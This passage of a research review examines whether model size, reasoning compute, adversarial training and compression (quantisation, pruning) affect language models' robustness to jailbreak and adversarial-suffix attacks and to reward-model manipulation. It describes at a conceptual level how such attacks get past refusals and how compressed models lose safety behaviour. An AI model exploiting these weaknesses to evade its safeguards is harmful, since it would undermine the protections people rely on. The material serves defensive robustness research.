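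Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness partly because they were more robust before adversarial training. Large and small models then improved at similar rates, so the larger models kept their lead without extending it or learning more from each example. Needing fewer examples still matters when they are scarce, for instance when people have to write the attacks by hand.

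These results give only limited support to the 2017 claim that adversarial training needs capacity. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist the attack, but the smallest Pythia model also learned to do so and kept its clean accuracy, unlike the small MNIST networks, which collapsed.

One reason may be that this perturbation set is much easier to defend against. The attacker can only add a few tokens at the end of the text, whereas an attacker on images can change every pixel. The original text stays intact, so a model could resist by ignoring a suspicious ending, which needs little capacity. Pre-training may also have given even the smallest Pythia model useful features that the MNIST networks had to learn from scratch during adversarial training.

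### Attacks that training did not cover

Howe and colleagues tested whether Pythia models trained against strings added at the end of the text could also resist strings placed elsewhere. A model that had learned only to ignore a strange ending should fail this test.

When the string appeared 90 percent of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their new robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Qwen2.5 models showed a similar pattern on Harmless, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model gained no protection from its training, though it did gain protection on Spam. When the string appeared at the start, no Pythia model was reliably protected. The group ran this test only once because it required a lot of compute.

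Models trained against GCG did, however, also resist BEAST, a weaker attack, in proportion to how well they resisted GCG. Model size made no difference to how much protection carried over.

When models were instead trained against a weak attack and tested against a strong one, small models gained more than larger ones, which had started out more robust. Training against RandomToken cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple rules are enough to lower a success rate near 100 percent, and that the larger models already had such rules or better ones.

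The 2024 report had found the opposite, that only the larger models benefited from RandomToken training. It tested the models with ten steps of GCG, whereas the later experiments used 128. A stronger attack can reverse the order of large and small models, as it has for some image classifiers.

### When attacker and defender both spend more

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute A it takes to reach a 2 percent success rate on a model that has had an amount D of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie close to straight lines, which corresponds to

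$$A=c\,D^{\,s}$$

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. They report that s is below 1 for every model size, without giving the individual values.

A slope below 1 favours the attacker because doubling the adversarial training compute less than doubles the compute an attack needs to reach a 2 percent success rate. If s were 0.5, the required attack compute would rise by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more than 2 percent of the time. At a slope of exactly 1, the success rate would stay at 2 percent. With any fixed model, then, the attacker's success rate rises if both sides keep doubling their compute.

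Larger models help by raising c. When defenders use the same share of pre-training compute, an attacker needs a larger share to reach a 2 percent success rate. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will eventually take more compute than defending it. The slope at a given size would still be below 1, but the defender could enlarge the model as well as train it for longer.

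This is an extrapolation, and it depends on the attack. The slope was even lower when the test attack differed from the training attack, as it usually does in practice. But there are ways to find training examples with less compute, and these could raise the slope.

The comparison also omits that a developer spends compute on adversarial training once, while an attacker spends it again for each input. This favours the developer, but at a 2 percent success rate, an attacker who tries 50 different inputs should succeed about once, which is enough for many purposes.

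### Refusals and safety training

Robustness rose steadily with model size on only one of the seven tasks, StrongREJECT, which was tested on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 55.6 percent of harmful requests and the largest refused 98.1 percent. The attack success rate counts only requests that a model refused before the attack, so the smallest model's lower initial refusal rate does not by itself explain why attacks on it succeeded more often.

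But these models had all had safety training, unlike the undefended classifiers. If larger models learn more from a given number of safety examples, the trend could come from the combination of size and safety training rather than from size alone. Howe and colleagues give this explanation, noting that the curve resembles those of their adversarially trained classifiers. Larger models may also be better at recognising which requests are harmful.

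To separate these effects, researchers would need to start with chat models of each size that have had no safety training, train them on the same safety examples, and test them at each stage. The classification experiments come close to this design, and in them the benefit of size before training depended heavily on the task.

Earlier work on chat models does not settle whether larger models are more robust. Howe and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues that found larger models somewhat harder for human testers to break, but the study covered only three sizes. They also cite a 2024 study by Anil and colleagues in which attacks based on in-context learning often worked better on larger models with longer context windows. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which implies that larger models have more tolerance, covers a different kind of attack.

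### Reward models at three sizes

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model isn't robust, the chatbot may learn to write answers that score well without being good. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested three reward models from the published Skywork-Reward-V2 family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. To the researchers' knowledge, none had any adversarial training.

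Three of the attacks edit a bad answer until it outscores a good one. One changes characters and words at random, another swaps tokens using gradients, and the third swaps in words that a second language model rates as plausible. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps, the maximum.

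| Parameters | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0 (198) | 86.3 (230) | 95.0 (111) | 0.46 |
| 3 billion | 57.3 (347) | 68.3 (308) | 89.7 (180) | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 84.0 (215) | 88.0 (166) | 93.7 (118) | 2.01 |

The mid-sized model is the most robust to all three editing attacks. Attacks that insert sentences succeed more often as size increases. The largest model is more than four times as likely as the smallest to reward an irrelevant sentence, though the rate is still low. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness does not necessarily increase with a model's size or general quality.

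One model at each size cannot establish a trend in either direction. Pythia's robustness varied widely between training runs, and the good result at 3 billion parameters may come from the same kind of variation. The models also differ in more than size, since the largest started from Llama 3.1 and the other two from Llama 3.2. The results do show that an eightfold increase in size does not reliably protect a reward model.

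Adversarial training had a larger and more predictable effect. Tamber and colleagues also built their own 3-billion-parameter reward models, with and without a combination of four kinds of adversarial training. The combination cut the success rate of random edits from 93.3 to 62.7 percent, of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3 to 64.7 percent, and of inserted sentences from 2.33 to 0.03 percent. It barely helped against plausible word swaps, which still succeeded 97.0 percent of the time. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell only slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9 percent.

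Their version without adversarial training and the Skywork model of the same size started from the same Llama model, but theirs was trained on far fewer human preferences. It was less robust to all four attacks. Random edits succeeded against it 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent for the Skywork model. The training recipes also differ in other ways, so the amount of data may not be the whole cause. Parameter count cannot be the cause, because the two models are the same size.

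The strength of the attack mattered even more in a test on a retrieval model, which ranks documents for a search query, than it did for Pythia. Strong adversarial training seemed to reduce the success rate of random edits from 72.2 to 9.3 percent. When the attack used a wider and longer search, the training still reduced its success rate, but only from 99.7 to 78.0 percent.

### More reasoning instead of more parameters

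A developer can also use more compute while a model is answering, without changing its weights. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer can let them write more. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so reasoning for ten times as many tokens takes about as much compute as running a model ten times larger at the original length.

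Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how more reasoning affected the robustness of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It improved robustness to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and did not tell the models what kind of attack to expect. There were important exceptions, including settings where more reasoning did not help. The researchers also explored new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

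Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that the effect extends beyond large proprietary models to smaller open ones, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, which also became more robust when they had to reason for longer. A model's robustness can therefore vary with how much computation it does, even though its parameter count stays the same.

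However, extra reasoning does not replace robust training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that differences in model size do not explain this. It proposes that reasoning lets a model apply a security instruction to an attacked input, but only if the parts of that input resemble the model's training data. If so, light fine-tuning on attacked examples would make the same amount of reasoning more effective. The gains in o1 could fit this explanation if the models' general training had already made them robust enough to benefit.

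The gains also depend on who can see the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that when the intermediate steps are accessible, more reasoning consistently makes a model less robust. This may be because each added step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of doing so, ten steps would reveal it about 10 percent of the time and a hundred steps about 63 percent, even if the final answer were always safe.

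## Quantised and pruned chat models, 2024 to 2026

Developers usually release an open chat model with 16 bits per weight, and many people run a 4-bit copy that fits on a laptop or phone. The 2017 claim was about adversarially trained image classifiers, but it suggests a prediction for these copies too. If robustness depends on the number of parameters, quantisation should do little harm, while pruning half the weights should do a lot. If it depends on the number of stored bits, as Bubeck and Sellke's argument allows, the 4-bit copy should be more fragile than the half-pruned model. The pruned model still needs about 9 bits per original weight, 8 for the values and 1 to record which weights remain, which is more than twice what the 4-bit copy stores.

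Tests of compressed chat models often merge three outcomes: whether the model refuses a plain harmful request, whether it resists an adversarial prompt, which wraps such a request in text designed to get past the refusal, and whether it stays coherent enough to write sensible text and follow instructions. Compression can change one of these without changing the others. A model that has lost coherence can also appear safe or unsafe, depending on how the test scores garbled replies.

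### Three kinds of compression on the same models

*UniComp* compares pruning, quantisation and distillation on two chat models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The methods include two forms of 4-bit quantisation: GPTQ, which adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for each rounding error, and AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most for typical inputs. The 2:4 pruning pattern sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero. Each cell gives the result for LLaMA and then for Qwen, in percent.

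| Version | School maths problems solved | Plain harmful requests refused | Adversarial prompts resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8 / 86.7 | 87.0 / 91.0 | 87.0 / 87.0 |
| 8-bit | 73.1 / 85.8 | 87.3 / 89.6 | 92.4 / 79.5 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 73.3 / 86.6 | 87.1 / 89.4 | 77.9 / 77.9 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.6 / 86.6 | 88.7 / 87.9 | 37.0 / 59.5 |
| Half pruned, SparseGPT | 36.9 / 74.9 | 80.1 / 81.9 | 87.1 / 35.0 |
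| Half pruned, Wanda | 19.5 / 75.8 | 77.9 / 85.9 | 91.0 / 35.0 |
| Half pruned, Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 4.4 / 39.4 | 59.5 / 83.8 | 91.0 / 81.9 |
| Distilled to about half the size | 51.6 / 64.3 | 35.6 / 81.2 | 87.9 / 35.0 |

Refusal rates on plain requests roughly follow parameter count. No quantised version fell more than about 3 points below the original, while every pruned or distilled version fell by at least 5. But parameter count cannot explain the size of the drop, because both Wanda versions of LLaMA keep half their weights and their refusal rates differ by 18 points. The distilled LLaMA also went through long retraining, which may have erased refusals regardless of its size.

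Resistance to adversarial prompts shows no such pattern. Quantising LLaMA with GPTQ kept every parameter and slightly raised the model's refusal of plain requests, but reduced its resistance to adversarial prompts from 87.0 to 37.0 percent. AWQ, which keeps the same number of weights at the same precision, reduced resistance only to 77.9 percent.

The scores for adversarial prompts may be unreliable, however. The researchers checked 13 of the automatic judge's labels for these prompts by hand and agreed with only 8. In the full results, 13 of the 19 scores for adversarial prompts also match a score for plain requests to two decimals, mostly one for a different model or method. This is unlikely to be chance, and the table may contain copying errors.

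*UniComp* also averages resistance to adversarial prompts, refusal of plain harmful requests, and handling of harmless requests that sound dangerous into one overall safety score. LLaMA scores 84.4 with GPTQ and 84.2 after distillation, where 100 means no change from the original. Yet the GPTQ version lost most of its resistance to adversarial prompts and kept its plain refusals, while the reverse was true of the distilled version. Because opposite changes can cancel out in the overall score, its near-zero correlation with retained capability (−0.04) is hard to interpret.

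The LLaMA model pruned in the 2:4 pattern appears to resist adversarial prompts better than the original, but this may only be because it cannot follow a complicated prompt. It solves 4.4 percent of the maths problems, down from 76.8, and its accuracy on a separate test of instruction-following fell from 28.3 to 12.3 percent.

Larger models usually tolerate compression better, which gives some support to the idea that they have spare capacity. Pruning half the weights with Wanda cut the score of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from 41.3 to 4.8 percent on the maths problems, and the score of one with 14 billion from 89.3 to 79.0 percent. However, these scores measure reasoning rather than resistance to attack.

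### Compression at equal memory

*UniComp* does not compare the methods at equal memory. The LLaMA model with half its weights pruned took up 14.96 gigabytes, as much as the original, because the file still stored the pruned weights as zeros. The 4-bit versions took up 5.40 gigabytes.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) reduced three 13-billion-parameter models to roughly the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, either by storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 or by pruning half of them in the 2:4 pattern. They then scored each version from 0 to 100 on general knowledge and eight aspects of trustworthiness, including accuracy on adversarially altered texts. With 8-bit weights, no score fell by as much as 3 points. Pruning lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three aspects, although it improved others in some models. *LLMCBench* (2024) likewise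 reports trustworthiness scores above 95 for quantised models and below 95 for pruned ones.

At equal memory, the quantised model, which keeps its parameters, stays closer to the original than the pruned one. This does not mean that more parameters make a chat model more robust. Hong and colleagues also tested models trained at 7 billion parameters from the start, and the 7-billion version of LLaMA-2 Chat beat the 13-billion version by more than 5 points on the adversarial texts. The 8-bit copy of the larger model had the same weakness as the larger model itself. A simpler explanation is that 8-bit rounding changes each weight so little that the copy behaves like the original, whether or not the original is robust. The 2023 BERT results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation too, because their pruning method copied the outputs of an already robust model.

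Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, compared small trained models with compressed larger ones. At 4 bits, the weights of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters take up about 0.75 gigabytes, slightly less than those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. The compressed model scored 67 to 69 percent on robustness, depending on the 4-bit method, against 62 percent for the smaller model. But at full precision, robustness stopped rising after 1.5 billion parameters, going from 69.4 percent at that size to 68.8 at 3 billion and 67.1 at 7 billion.

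Lin and colleagues also pruned half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model, which lowered its robustness score to 58.6 percent with SparseGPT and 61.0 percent with Wanda. Both 4-bit versions scored about 68 percent. The pruned models kept 87 to 91 percent of the original score, whereas *UniComp* reported about 96 percent for the same two methods on a model of the same name. The two studies used different calibration texts to choose which weights to prune, which may explain part of the gap.

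Reducing precision too far can also harm a model. Hong and colleagues found that 4-bit versions of LLaMA-2 Chat lost less than 5 points on any aspect tested and gained on some. The ethics score, for example, rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. At 3 bits, the GPTQ model lost about 8 points on general knowledge but about 50 on avoiding toxic text. It answered 80 percent of the prompts meant to elicit such text, while versions with more bits answered 10 to 60 percent. It also failed to follow formatting instructions, writing "pos" where the task required "positive".

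Hong's group attributes both failures to the model no longer following instructions, since its instructions were to avoid toxic content. AWQ at 3 bits avoided both failures with the same number of parameters and the same nominal precision.

Some of these scores are harder to compare because Hong and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer on adversarial texts but as a safe answer in the privacy tests. A model that starts refusing more often therefore loses points for robustness and gains them for privacy, even if nothing else about it has changed.

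### Qwen3 at two sizes

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) tested Qwen3 chat models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers gave the larger model 300 plain harmful requests and the smaller one 450, and used another language model to judge whether each reply complied. For the smaller model, they also marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30 percent of its three-word sequences were repeats. Results are given as percentages.

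| Version | Compliance, 4 billion | Compliance, 1.7 billion | Incoherent replies, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14.67 | 56.67 | 3.11 |
| 8-bit | 13.33 | 59.78 | 3.78 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 11.00 | 60.22 | 7.55 |
| 4-bit, standard | 19.00 | 77.56 | 42.00 |

At 4 billion parameters, the standard 4-bit version complied with 57 requests, compared with 44 for the original. Each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be chance, and the researchers report no confidence intervals. When a different judge model scored responses to 426 plain requests, the rates were much higher, at 35.9 percent for the original and 44.1 percent for the 4-bit version. This makes a real increase more likely, but its size is still uncertain.

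The same 4-bit model also complied more often with requests to deceive, in 53.7 percent of cases compared with 42.7 percent. Loss of coherence is an unlikely cause at this size, because the model's score for following explicit instructions fell by only 1 point.

At 1.7 billion parameters, compliance rose from 56.67 percent in the original model to 77.56 percent in the standard 4-bit version, but many of the 4-bit version's replies were incoherent. Of its 450 replies, about 349 were compliant and 189 were incoherent, so at least 88 were both. That leaves at most 261 replies, or 58.0 percent, that were compliant and coherent, compared with at least 241, or 53.6 percent, for the original. Coherent compliance therefore rose by no more than about 4 points, and may have fallen sharply. Other abilities also fell sharply, including accuracy on programming problems, which dropped from 41.5 to 9.2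 percent.

Agnihotri and colleagues also conclude that resistance to adversarial prompts does not reliably carry over from a full-precision model to its 4-bit version.

Parameter count cannot explain the differences within either column, because all four versions have the same number of parameters. Nominal precision cannot explain them either, because AWQ and the standard method both use 4 bits, yet at 4 billion parameters one version complied less often than the original and the other more often.

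### The pattern of the rounding error

A larger survey, Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), found the same variation between methods, but AWQ did badly. It covered 51 combinations of model and precision. In nine of them, text quality stayed stable or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ.

These two methods reduced refusals by 62 and 68 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but by 23 and 21 points in the 3-billion version. The larger model also lost less under the same compression in *UniComp*'s maths results.

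Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked whether such changes come from the size of the rounding error or from its pattern. Kaya built copies of two models with mirrored errors, along with copies whose errors were shuffled or random but equally large. A mirrored copy moves each weight as far as rounding does, but in the opposite direction. For example, if rounding changes two weights from 0.33 and 0.48 to 0.30 and 0.50, the mirrored copy changes them to 0.36 and 0.46.

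Real 4-bit rounding raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content from 18.0 to 24.2 percent when the test supplied the opening of a compliant reply. It lowered the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B complied with adversarial prompts from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

The shuffled and random errors changed the two rates by an average of +0.4 and −1.1 points. The mirrored errors changed them by −3.0 points for Qwen and +3.7 for Llama, which appeared to reverse the real effects, though neither change was significant alone. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular rounding error, not just on how far the weights moved.

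This helps explain why studies disagree about 4-bit models, since two files with the same name and nominal precision may contain different errors. It also limits what either version of the capacity account can predict, because the real, shuffled and mirrored copies behave differently even though they have the same number of parameters and their weights are perturbed by the same amount.

### Removing weights tied to unsafe output

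Si, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* that removing parameters can make a model safer, which suggests that not every parameter helps safety. They set to zero the weights that contribute more to a model's unsafe replies than to its safe ones.

Their method calculates Wanda's score, a weight's absolute size times the size of its input, separately for unsafe and safe replies, then divides one by the other:

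$$I=\frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Both scores contain the same weight, so its size almost cancels out and the ratio mainly reflects how much more active the weight's input is during unsafe replies. At each step, the method removes 10 percent of the weights in one component, such as part of an attention layer, and recalculates the scores. It stops once it has removed about 3 percent of the model's weights.

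Step-by-step pruning of a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters reduced unsafe replies to harmful requests from 22.8 to 1.17 percent. The success rates of four automated attacks fell from between 46 and 54 percent to between 1 and 22 percent. Pruning about 3 percent in a single pass, spread evenly across components, reduced unsafe replies only to 11.2 percent and lowered the score for general usefulness from 8.07 to 2.70. The step-by-step method lowered that score to 7.13.

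Part of the improvement came from the pruned model refusing more requests overall, including 46.0 percent of harmless ones, up from 22.7 percent. A model that refused every request would be perfectly safe by these measures and need almost no capacity, like the MNIST classifiers that gave the same answer for every input and so could not be changed by any attack.

Refusals of harmless requests rose less in a Mistral model with 23 billion parameters, from 16.3 to 24.3 percent, while unsafe replies fell from 15.8 to 3.8 percent. A larger model may have more capacity to separate harmful from harmless requests, but three models from one family are little evidence for that.

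The effect also occurred without pruning. A long instruction telling the 7-billion-parameter model to put safety first eliminated unsafe replies without changing any weights, and held the four attacks to success rates of 8 percent or less. With this instruction, the model refused 59.7 percent of harmless requests, even more than after pruning, but its general usefulness was slightly higher.

Factorising large weight matrices into smaller ones also removes parameters. According to *Decomposed Trust*, this generally improves the adversarial robustness of language models but reduces their fairness.

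### Checks for a compressed model

Anyone deploying a compressed model should test the exact file they plan to use, because even repeating the same method can give a different result. When Hong and colleagues changed only the random calibration text, 4-bit GPTQ scores for fairness, ethics and resistance to misleading examples could vary by more than 5 points. Capability scores are a poor substitute for this test. When Kaya made a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the usual rounding error, the likelihood it assigned to ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with adversarial prompts was 5.8 points lower.

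Individual replies are not enough to show that compression has changed a model's overall behaviour. In Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies received a different judged label from the original on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the overall rate did not change significantly. A comparison should therefore use the same several hundred prompts for the original and compressed versions, and include an 8-bit copy to show how much variation to expect.

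A fair test also needs an uncompressed model of equal size. If the aim is to choose a model for practical use, the two should take up equal memory, as in the comparison between a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters and a 16-bit model with 0.5 billion. A test of the capacity account should instead match the number of parameters. It should compare an 8-billion-parameter model that has had half its weights pruned with a model trained with 4 billion, preferably on the same data and with the same safety training. Otherwise, a loss of robustness after pruning could come from damage done by compression rather than from the smaller size.

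Evaluators should search for attacks on the compressed model itself, because a fixed set of adversarial prompts can miss weaknesses that compression has introduced. They should also try the attacks that worked on the original, since rounding can make a search fail without making the model safer, as may have happened with the 8-bit BERT. Both versions should be tested with the same range of attack compute, because success rates in Howe and colleagues' results for Pythia depended heavily on how long the attack ran.

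Evaluators should report garbled replies separately and count a reply as harmful compliance only if it is coherent. They should also include harmless requests, because a drop in compliance may only reflect added caution. The compliance rate of Kaya's 4-bit Llama was 10.3 percentage points lower on adversarial prompts, but its refusal rate was also 5.7 points higher on harmless requests written in the same style.
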